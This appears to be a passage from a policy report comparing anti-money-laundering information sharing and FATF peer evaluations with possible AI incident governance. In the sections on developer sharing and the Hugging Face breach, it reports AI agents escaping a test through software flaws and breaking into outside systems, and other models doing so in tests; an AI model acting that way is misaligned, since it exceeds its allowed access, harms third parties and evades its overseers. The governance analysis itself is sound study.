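Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the detailed rules in *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*. Both banks must register with FinCEN and renew every year, and the sender must check that the recipient has registered. The recipient may use the information to identify and report crime, to meet its other anti-money-laundering duties, or to decide whether to open an account or allow a transaction. A legal safe harbour protects banks that follow these rules from liability for sharing the information or for failing to tell the customer. If the information gives the recipient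 reason to suspect the customer, the recipient generally has to file its own suspicious activity report.

Sharing is voluntary, and banks hesitated to use section 314(b) for fraud because they were unsure whether it applied, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). In June 2026, almost 25 years after Congress passed the law, FinCEN confirmed that it did. Its guidance also confirms that banks may share information in real time and warn a bank with no known connection to the customer. The first bank could therefore warn others before the consultancy applied to them. The U.S. Treasury's examples of what banks can send include surveillance footage, internet addresses and patterns such as a new payee followed by a large transfer.

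Other countries have chosen different arrangements:

| Scheme | Who shares what | Voluntary? | Protection for firms | Protection for customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, UK, since 2015 | Banks and investigators share intelligence on cases and criminal methods | Yes | A 2013 law lets firms give information to the National Crime Agency without breaching confidentiality | Data protection law still applies |
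| COSMIC, Singapore, since 2024 | Six large banks share details of customers who show several warning signs | Yes, at launch | No civil liability if a bank shares in good faith and with reasonable care | A bank must make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it closes an account |
| EU information-sharing partnerships, from July 2027 | Firms covered by anti-money-laundering rules, sometimes with authorities, share information mainly about higher-risk customers | Yes | An explicit legal basis, once supervisors have checked the safeguards | Firms must assess privacy risks, and may not act on shared information without assessing it themselves |
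| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, from 2020 | Five banks pooled payment data on business customers | Yes | No dedicated safe harbour | Codes replaced customers' names |

The British taskforce relies on investigators to bring banks together. The National Economic Crime Centre and the City of London Police lead it, according to FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026). COSMIC, a platform run by Singapore's central bank, deals more directly with customers who move to another bank. A bank that has reported a customer and decided to end the relationship can post an alert there for the other banks. COSMIC initially covered only three risks: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

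The Dutch project, the most ambitious of the four, looked for suspicious patterns across the combined payments of five banks, including patterns that no bank could see alone. It therefore needed data on ordinary customers as well as suspicious ones. The Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to allow joint monitoring on a larger scale would lead to mass surveillance by banks. The EU then adopted its new regulation, which limits sharing mainly to customers who present a higher risk or whose risk a bank still needs to determine. The banks scaled the project back in 2024 because they could no longer expect to pool everyone's payments.

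The EU rule protects privacy but makes it harder to find criminals whom no one yet suspects. That seems the right choice for AI. Pooling several developers' logs might reveal a scammer who uses each company's service only a little, but the logs would also contain millions of people's medical questions and private letters. A warning about a named account or a particular software flaw exposes far less private information.

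### What FATF found

FATF counted at least 84 public-private partnerships worldwide, using a September 2025 survey and published material. It defines them as standing mechanisms through which authorities and private firms share information or cooperate. In the survey, 52 jurisdictions reported at least one domestic partnership and 18 reported more than one. FATF's standards do not require such partnerships.

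The total includes very different arrangements, some still being developed. France's committee on terrorist financing brings 16 financial firms together three or four times a year to discuss threats and trends. Indonesia's online platform gives banks a watchlist of suspects and requires them to add what they know. More than 75% of responding jurisdictions use partnerships to share general information such as warning signs, while between 55% and 66% use them to share details such as intelligence on cases (FATF, 2026).

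The study describes information sharing among private firms as still developing in most jurisdictions. The 84 partnerships do not show that banks in most countries can warn each other, because under FATF's definition a partnership "may" allow such sharing but does not have to. Only 55 of the more than 200 jurisdictions in the network answered the survey, and those with a partnership to describe had more reason to reply.

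FATF's case studies are promising, but they are selected examples. In Saudi Arabia, a bank noticed that a company selling phones was making payments to a biochemical company. Authorities froze the company's assets and prosecuted one person, and after a workshop on the case, other banks began checking similar businesses more closely. In Singapore, one bank's report about a company's under-invoicing and phantom shipments led other banks to report too, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. A court later sentenced the company's chief financial officer to 20 years in prison for defrauding 16 financial institutions of more than $469 million. Sharing helped investigators build that case, but it clearly did not stop the fraud early, since there were 16 victims.

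### What AI developers share

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several leading developers, has an information-sharing agreement. The slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop list three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking skills

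The threats category covers attacks on models rather than attacks that use them. A developer can suspend a scammer without finding a flaw in its model, an attack on it or a dangerous new capability, so the scammer's details may not fit any of the three categories. The June warnings at OpenAI fit better because they showed agents using advanced hacking skills to escape a test. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. If OpenAI had told them in June what its agents were doing, they might have checked their test environments sooner.

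The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, and the slides advise against information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. US banking law deliberately allows this, and a warning under section 314(b) can oblige the recipient to report to FinCEN. The slides' advice is reasonable, because a company may share less if each warning creates legal work for the recipient. But if developers can discuss a serious incident among themselves indefinitely, governments may not learn about it. A sensible compromise would let developers exchange technical warnings freely while still requiring each company to report incidents involving its own models.

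The US government has set up a second channel. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help distribute patches. The White House launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle (Hale, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). Its members include developers of openly available models, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

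Gold Eagle launched within days of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws. It could help other companies repair such flaws once someone has found them, but it was not designed to identify whose agents are behind an attack or to pass on the names of suspended users. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown but expect it to help organisations decide what to repair first. The executive order gives participants no protection from lawsuits or antitrust claims.

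### The antitrust dispute

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts judge most agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of motive.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers from sharing safety information even when sharing it would clearly help. The issue became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the general idea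 but said the work did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Warning a rival about a dangerous user would be quite different from agreeing with it to slow development.

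The companies' request has met resistance in Washington:

- Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
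- The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. By then, the companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Some senators tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defence legislation, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse, but it too proposes a way to structure safety talks.

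The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. The discussion concerns agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are legally riskier than exchanging warnings. If existing law can accommodate such agreements, it should also accommodate a warning about a scammer. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

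The FTC and the Department of Justice are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. But guidelines mainly indicate when the agencies are likely to object. They do not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September lawsuit. Only Congress could offer firmer protection, and an article in Lawfare suggests that it could model this on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

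### Would a safe harbour like section 314(b) help?

Section 314(b) protects a bank when it passes on information. It does not give banks general permission to make business decisions together. An AI law built the same way would treat these messages differently:

| What one developer tells another | Would the safe harbour cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| An account ran romance scams, with the payment details it used | Yes |
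| Agents got out of a test through a particular software flaw | Yes, if the law covers accidents as well as crimes |
| An unreleased model has a dangerous new capability | Perhaps, but the news could also help a rival plan its products |
| Both companies should stop testing for a month | No, because this proposes an agreement |

Such a law would therefore address the worry about warnings without resolving the dispute over a coordinated slowdown. It makes sense to keep the two issues separate, because senators who reject an exemption for a slowdown might still accept one for warnings, especially if recipients could use the information only for safety and security. That limit would be hard to enforce, since engineers cannot forget what they learn about a rival's model. Developers could reduce the problem by sharing only the flaw and how to fix it, not the model's other abilities or its release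 date.

Each developer could still decide by itself how to respond to a warning. If one company reported a flaw in widely used testing software, the others could each stop their tests without agreeing with one another to stop. If an emergency required all of them to stop at once, a government order would be safer than a private agreement, because the companies would not be deciding together how much to compete.

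The safe harbour might be more useful against claims from users than against antitrust claims. A developer that wrongly calls someone a scammer could face a lawsuit, and the mistake could shut that person out of several major models at once. Singapore's requirement that banks make their own assessment and hear from the customer would be worth copying for permanent bans. A developer could still suspend the account briefly while it checked. The hesitation over fraud also suggests that lawmakers should list what the safe harbour covers, including near misses, because companies may not use it if they have to guess its limits.

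Legal protection would not have solved the main problem in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face before the break-in because it did not know that its agents would go there, and the published accounts do not mention antitrust concerns. The breach also shows why a list of registered AI developers would be too narrow. Under section 314(b), both sides have to be registered financial institutions, but the next victim of an AI agent could be a hospital, a wiki or a government website. A safe harbour for AI should therefore cover warnings to anyone who appears to be at risk.

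### Warnings across borders

The US safe harbour mostly does not cover sharing with foreign banks. A foreign bank qualifies only if US law requires it to have an anti-money-laundering programme, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). FinCEN explained in 2025 that the Bank Secrecy Act does not forbid US banks from sharing the facts behind a suspicious activity report with foreign banks, as long as they do not reveal whether a report exists, and it encouraged them to share where appropriate. But a bank that shares with a foreign institution outside the scheme does so without the safe harbour and must also consider foreign law. The EU's partnerships will be able to include firms from several member states, but this solves the problem only within the EU.

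An American safe harbour for AI would have similar limits. If OpenAI warned Mistral, a French developer, about a user, the safe harbour could protect OpenAI from certain claims in US courts, but it could not protect either company from European competition or data protection law. Sharing software flaws with a Chinese developer would also raise security concerns, which an antitrust waiver could not remove.

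Governments could write matching safe harbours and recognise each other's, first covering information that is useful for defence and reveals little about users or unreleased models. Until they do, a developer that is unsure about warning a foreign company could send the warning through its own government, which is slower, or tell the company only about the flaw and how to fix it, without naming any user.

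## Do peer evaluations and public lists change what countries do?

Matching safe harbours depend on each government doing what it agreed to do. In finance, FATF's evaluations and public lists put pressure on governments to do so. There is good evidence that this pressure changes laws, but results have improved less than laws have. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect on laws comes from banks and investors avoiding listed countries.

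### One evaluation from start to finish

Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries FATF evaluated in its fifth round, which began in 2024. Belgium's evaluation took about a year and a half, most of it before and after the site visit.

Under FATF's procedures, a country submits information about its risks and recent changes to its laws at least seven months before assessors visit. FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them. The assessors, supported by FATF's secretariat, review the laws on paper and choose the areas that need the most attention. About four months before the visit, the country sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies.

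The assessors spent three weeks in Belgium in January and February 2025. A typical visit includes nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. The assessors can ask to meet bank staff without a government official in the room if they think the staff would speak less openly with one there.

The evaluators then give two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they rate the country's laws and institutions against each of the forty Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves eleven outcomes, such as prosecuting launderers and confiscating criminal money, and grade each as high, substantial, moderate or low. The Institute for Financial Integrity explains that "moderate" means the country needs major improvements.

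Belgium did much better on the first set, with ratings of compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the forty Recommendations, but nine of its eleven outcomes were only moderate, according to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025). FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates the country fully compliant with the Recommendation on having sanctions available, yet finds that its financial supervisors rarely use them and hardly ever publish a decision that names the firm. Prosecutors were short of staff and money, so they favoured cases in which they could seize assets easily over complex ones. One failure was in the law itself, which did not make any authority responsible for licensing and supervising virtual-asset companies.

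The assessors had to leave at least 29 weeks between the visit and the plenary debate. In that time, the country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors to settle disagreements. Outside reviewers also comment but cannot change the report. All FATF members receive the draft six weeks before the plenary. The plenary usually discusses about five disputed points for three to four hours and can change the text only by consensus. It adopted Belgium's report in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and FATF published the report in December after a final quality check.

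Belgium now has three years to carry out "key recommended actions", such as giving investigators more resources. If it does not, FATF will send a mission to meet its ministers, then may issue a public statement and consider suspending Belgium's membership.

### How a country gets on and off the grey list

The ratings also determine whether a country moves towards the grey list. The table compares Belgium's results with the thresholds in the October 2024 version of FATF's procedures, which FATF has since amended. The six core Recommendations cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.

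| Rating | Belgium | Closer follow-up | Referral for possible grey-listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations not met or only partly met | 7 (1 not met, 6 partly met) | 1 not met, or 5 partly met | 15 |
| Core Recommendations not met or only partly met | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weak outcomes | 9 moderate, none low | 6 moderate, or 1 low | 9 moderate or low, at least 2 of them low; or 6 low |

A country needs to reach only one threshold in a column. Belgium therefore fell well inside closer follow-up but avoided referral. It was nearer to referral than its technical ratings suggest, because it would have been referred if two of its nine moderate outcomes had dropped to low.

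After referral, a country normally has a year to carry out its recommended actions before FATF lists it. If important problems remain, FATF agrees a new action plan with the government, asks for a high-level political commitment to it, and then publishes the country's name. A country can also enter the process if another delegation nominates it, or if it refuses to take part in evaluations or publish the results.

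To get off the list, the country has to complete its plan and convince a visiting team that the reforms are working and will last. The team has at least five members and usually stays for two days. In October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless reforms sped up.

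A government that breaks its commitment, or makes too little progress, can end up on the black list. FATF then asks other countries to have their banks check customers there more closely, as it does for Myanmar. For Iran and North Korea, it asks for stronger countermeasures, such as stopping their banks from opening branches abroad. FATF doesn't ask for these measures against grey-listed countries. It only encourages governments to take its findings into account when they assess risk, and tells them not to cut off whole groups of customers.

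### Does listing work, and why?

Morse, a political scientist, said in a talk on the book *The Bankers' Blacklist* that the number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 about six years later. FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010. The timing is striking because governments had had a strong reason to act since the attacks of September 2001, yet many of the laws they passed soon afterwards had large gaps.

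Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of the increase to banks. A bank has to check risky customers more carefully or face fines, but it has no obvious way to measure the risk of a whole country. FATF's list gives it a simple measure that it can put into its risk model. Payments to and from the listed country then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop serving it. Local banks, which normally resist new regulation, start lobbying their government for the reforms that will get the country off the list.

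Morse's statistical analysis of 2010 to 2015 found that listing reduced the amount that a country's banks owed to foreigners, including foreign deposits and loans. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) repeated the analysis and found that the model had left out any observation that lacked data on even one control variable, such as a country's other economic conditions. This cut the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. Without the control variables, the fall still appeared among the 10 countries but not across all 47. The paper also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds.

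Case-Ruchala and Nance's result shows that Morse's estimate does not hold for listed countries in general. Listing may still have a financial effect, because their analysis of the larger sample had no control variables and so could not separate the effect of listing from everything else that happened to those countries. They also did not test whether listing changed laws.

Other studies do find a financial effect:

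- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used machine learning to estimate the effect of grey-listing and found a large, statistically significant fall in capital inflows.
- *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after FATF's announcements, which makes gradual economic decline a less likely explanation, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

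In an economy with an annual output of $200 billion, a loss of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP would be $650 million to $1.3 billion a quarter. Money flowing out changed less, and the estimates for it were less reliable.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) analysed data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and found that grey-listed countries received fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. The decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls of their own. One would expect the opposite if careful banks in well-regulated countries were causing the decline. Perhaps banks with poor controls find it easier to avoid a listed country than to check each payment, though the payment data cannot show their motives.

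Listing probably reduces the money flowing into many countries, but the effect varies and may be very small in some. In the Philippines, Morse found little change after the first listing, but a sharp fall in foreign bank lending once FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. This suggests that the threat of a more serious listing matters as much as the listing itself.

Fear could also produce reforms before any money is lost, because a finance minister who believes that investors will leave has a reason to change the law first. Case-Ruchala and Nance mention other explanations from earlier research, including peer pressure, embarrassment and officials becoming convinced that money laundering is a serious problem. These could all operate together, and existing studies do not show how much each contributes.

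Lists have less influence on governments that are already isolated or have stronger reasons to resist. Iran has had an action plan since 2016 and still has not carried out most of it, despite FATF's call for countermeasures. FATF's first listing programme began in 2000 and named 24 countries within two years. Some complied, others did so only in part, and some did not comply at all. The programme ended after strong criticism from the World Bank and the IMF.

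### Better laws, weaker results

Passing a law is usually the easiest way to satisfy an evaluator. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states meet or largely meet FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly, and that those in wealthy countries are among the worst. FATF's own 2022 review of the previous round of evaluations also found that countries had improved their laws far more than their results.

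The first fifth-round reports follow the same pattern. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* gives results for Austria, Belgium, Italy, Latvia, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore. Their 42 ratings on the first six outcomes were 4 high, 20 substantial and 18 moderate. Six of the seven countries received only a moderate rating on the fourth outcome, which covers businesses outside finance, such as lawyers and dealers in precious stones.

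Halliday, Levi and Reuter's more basic criticism, in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), was that FATF's evaluations lacked the data to show whether a country's efforts had reduced money laundering. No one knows how much money criminals launder, so a rise in convictions could mean that the police are catching more launderers or that there are more launderers to catch.

FATF started rating effectiveness in 2013, and its fifth round of evaluations gives those ratings more weight. The new round also shortens the cycle to six years and gives each country a list of actions with deadlines (FATF, 2022). These changes make it harder for a government to pass a law and then ignore it. But they only partly answer the criticism, because assessors still rely mainly on statistics and case studies about what the authorities did. FATF considers a system effective if it investigates, prosecutes and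 confiscates well, whether or not that reduces crime.

Belgium could not show that prosecutors outside Brussels consistently sought help from other countries when they needed it, because nobody had collected complete figures. A government that keeps poor records may therefore receive a worse rating than its work deserves. This gives governments a useful incentive to keep better records, but a country with few trained staff will find it harder to do so.

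### Who gets listed

FATF put 22 of Africa's 54 countries on the grey list during its fourth round of evaluations, according to Ibekaku-Nwagwu's *FATF February 2026 Plenary* (Commonwealth Lawyers Association, 2026). They stayed on it for about three years on average. Morocco got off in two years, while Burkina Faso took more than four and a half. Eight African countries were still on the list in February 2026, and four of those have since left it.

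Ibekaku-Nwagwu argues that many of the failures came from a lack of money and skilled staff, not unwillingness to comply, and that FATF should find out why a country is struggling before listing it. The argument for the current system is that criminals can exploit a country's weaknesses whatever their cause, so banks abroad need to know about the risk. However, listing makes less sense as an incentive if a government already wants to reform but cannot afford to.

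The fifth round takes some account of this. FATF now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion of money in circulation and bank deposits. Smaller and poorer countries can still be listed, but they usually remain under their regional body's supervision. Some of the least developed countries also get two years instead of one to improve before FATF decides whether to list them.

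A different complaint concerns the United States, which FATF has never grey-listed. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the country the lowest ratings on company ownership, for both its law and its results, because people could set up companies in many states without recording who really owned them. Launderers can use such companies as the gang in the earlier example used its sham consultancy. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

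The thresholds help explain this without assuming any special favour. Company ownership is not one of the six core Recommendations, and a single low outcome rating is not enough for referral. A country can therefore have one gap that matters to criminals worldwide and still avoid the list because it does well elsewhere. But FATF's members decide which Recommendations count as core. Another delegation could nominate the United States, though it would have to accept the political consequences, and FATF needs a consensus to publish a statement about any country.

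FATF has put pressure on some rich countries. Monaco was on the grey list until October, Kuwait joined it in February, and FATF once threatened to expel Austria, one of its own members. The evidence that countries are treated unequally is therefore strongest for the consequences of poor ratings. A bad report can do much more harm to a country that depends on a few foreign banks than to one whose currency and banks other countries rely on.

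### What could an evaluation of AI incident readiness test?

An evaluation of AI incident response would have an important advantage over FATF's evaluations, because governments can stage an AI incident and time the response, whereas nobody can stage a realistic money-laundering case and measure whether crime falls. The assessors could use a drill, based on the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents from an unknown developer attack a company in another country.

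| Ability | What assessors could check on paper | What they could test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive a warning | The government has named a contact office | Call the office on a Sunday night and time the reply |
| Find the developer | The office can demand information from every frontier developer | Send it logs from planted test agents and see whether it traces them |
| Stop the activity | Someone has the legal power to order a short suspension | Ask a developer to suspend a harmless test agent |
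| Warn victims abroad | The law allows confidential sharing with other countries | Check whether the right foreign office receives a usable warning |
| Learn about incidents early | Developers have a duty to report | Compare past reports with incidents that victims and researchers found |

The last row matters because a drill mostly tests whether people can respond once they know there is a problem. In OpenAI's case, staff saw warning signs for weeks but did not think they needed to stop the test. Assessors would have to read internal alerts and interview the people who received them, with the same right to private meetings that FATF's assessors have.

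Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would not need the full evaluation. They could instead show that they can receive a warning, pass it to a hospital or power company, and preserve evidence. Only a few countries, above all the United States and China, would need the full evaluation, but its results would depend on access to the companies and governments with the most to hide.

FATF's timetable would not suit AI, because assessors would be judging arrangements for one generation of models and publishing after companies had released the next. A short, unannounced drill every few months would be more useful, with a full review every two years or so. FATF's practice of asking other governments about their experience with the country under review is worth keeping, because they can report unanswered requests that won't appear in the country's own paperwork.

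Officials can prepare for drills, and a good result in a simple exercise might give false confidence. Assessors could vary the scenario and publish the response times and the problems the office has fixed since the previous drill, but they should withhold details that would help an attacker.

### Why company self-reports are not enough

The closest existing arrangement for AI covers companies. Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework for developers that follow the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. Companies answer a set of questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and deal with incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

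The framework is useful because companies have to put their practices in writing, outsiders can compare them, and a false answer could damage a company's reputation. It also costs much less than sending assessors. But its questions cover what a company does in general, so a company can answer truthfully without revealing how well its procedures work. For example, OpenAI could have correctly written in June 2026 that it monitored its agents and had staff on call to deal with alerts. Neither statement would have revealed that the staff had let the test continue.

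Countries described their virtual-asset rules much more favourably in FATF's survey than assessors did, which is a reason to expect a similar gap between self-reports and assessments in AI. Self-reports could still be a starting point for an AI evaluation, as a country's written submission is for FATF. National assessors could pick a few of each company's answers and ask for proof. If a developer reports that it can suspend an agent within an hour, they could ask to watch it do so.

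### What would replace the banks?

A bad rating changes little if nobody acts on it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strong incentive for countries to meet agreed standards for regulating AI. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions that met the standards, and national regulators would supervise the companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export important supplies, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions.

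Like FATF, this proposal would check a country's regulators instead of every company in the world. A government with its own AI industry would have a reason to pass the evaluation, because its companies would otherwise lose foreign customers. But to penalize a country that failed, governments would have to pass trade restrictions and enforce them against each other, whereas FATF can publish a mildly worded list and let banks decide how to respond. Customs officials would also struggle to tell whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a product or write its software.

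Private companies could provide some of the pressure. Possible equivalents of the banks include:

- cloud companies, which could demand more checks before renting large amounts of computing power to a developer in a country with a poor rating
- insurers, which could charge more to cover a business that relies on that developer's models
- hospitals, banks and public agencies, which could choose a different supplier

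Banks use FATF's list because regulators can fine them for taking on a risky customer without proper checks. Morse puts anti-money-laundering fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. A hospital that buys access to an AI model currently faces no comparable penalty for ignoring the incident record of the developer's country. A legislature could create one by requiring buyers in critical sectors to consider the country's rating and explain their choice.

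The larger difficulty is that grey-listed countries usually need foreign banks more than those banks need them, whereas most of the world needs AI models from the United States and China. If either country failed an evaluation, few businesses elsewhere would give up its models, and few governments would want to start a trade war over the result. A ban would hurt a small country with a promising developer far more, even if a failure there posed less danger. The EU might have enough buying power to put pressure on American companies, but it would bear some of the cost itself.

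A trade ban is therefore a poor first step. Publishing the drill results and tying each penalty to the failure would make more sense. If an office leaked a report, other countries could withhold sensitive technical details from it until it improved its security. If a government could not make its developers respond to an emergency call, foreign regulators could require those companies to keep a local representative with the power to suspend agents. Regulators could do this without waiting for an international consensus, and a company would find it much cheaper to comply than to leave the market.

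Assessors should also avoid lowering a country's rating because it reports many incidents. Otherwise, a government could improve its score by discouraging reports, and the country with the most open developers might look like the most dangerous. It would be better to mark a country down for incidents that outsiders discovered first, or that its authorities knew about and failed to pass on.

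## How much crime does the system stop, and what harm does it do?

A country can earn good ratings from FATF without showing that crime there has fallen. A more direct test compares the money authorities take from criminals with the money criminals make. Published estimates suggest that authorities take roughly 0.1% to 2% of criminal income. These estimates rely on very uncertain figures for that income and don't count crimes the system prevented. The system's harms are easier to document. Banks have cut off customers in whole countries, and some governments have used the rules against their critics.

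### How much money do authorities seize?

Two of the main estimates cover the world. Pietschmann and Walker produced one for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), and Pol produced the other in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) covers the European Union.

| Estimate | Taken from criminals each year | Criminal money each year | Share taken |
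| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pietschmann and Walker, world | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU | €2.4 billion seized or frozen, €1.2 billion finally confiscated | €110 billion from illicit markets | 2.2% seized, 1.1% confiscated |
| Pol, world | About $3 billion recovered | About $3 trillion | 0.1% |

Pietschmann and Walker took their figure for laundering from a review of earlier studies, which gave a range of $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion for 2009. The seizure figures came from US State Department data on 62 countries, and more than 80% of the money seized was in North America. Other countries must have seized something, but even if the true total was twice as high, the share of laundered money seized would still be only 0.4%. By comparison, authorities seized more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine.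 Pietschmann and Walker warn that no method of estimating money laundering is a "gold standard".

Europol asked national asset recovery offices what they had seized between 2010 and 2014. Twenty-one offices gave figures for seized or frozen assets, but only 15 could say how much the courts had finally confiscated. Europol averaged the answers, leaving out each year's highest and lowest figures, and scaled the result up to the whole EU.

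Leaving out the highest figure lowers the share seized from about 8% to 2.2%. In every year, the office with the most seizures reported between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, more than Europol estimated for the entire EU. A total should include huge freezes, even though a few of them can distort an average and courts may later release the assets.

The share seized depends just as much on the estimate of criminal income. Europol's estimate of €110 billion is 0.9% of the EU's GDP, whereas Pietschmann and Walker put criminal income worldwide at 3.6% of GDP. If the higher rate applied in the EU, the share seized would fall to 0.5%.

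Pol's calculation is deliberately rough. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on an economics blog, quotes Pol as "necessarily applying a broad brush", and Pol's paper calls the data "poorly validated", so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But the estimate would have to be enormously wrong for the system to be recovering most criminal money. FATF (2025) also reports that more than 80% of jurisdictions have low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets.

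### What do seizures leave out?

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure. A fraudster who gives up because no bank will open an account leaves nothing to seize, so seizure figures leave out the crimes the system prevents. Banks' reports can also help police solve crimes even when they recover little money.

There is good evidence that police use the reports. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used reports from banks and other businesses in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those who used them most often found them helpful for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing case.

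The evidence for deterrence is much weaker. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Price is a useful test because launderers who face a greater risk of arrest should charge more. But Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises.

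Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, similarly concludes that nobody can yet show that the controls have substantially reduced any type of crime. This is partly because data are missing, since evaluators assume that preventive work has an effect instead of measuring it. Levi also thinks eliminating serious crime is too strict a test, because breaking up an especially dangerous group could be worthwhile even if the number of crimes stayed the same.

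Anthony (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also challenges the value of the intelligence. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* estimates that reports from businesses led to only about 275 of the US tax agency's criminal investigations in 2025. Anthony argues that if police mostly consult the reports after they suspect someone, they could get the same records with a warrant. However, police need to know which bank to ask before they can use a warrant, while one search of FinCEN's database covers reports from all of them.

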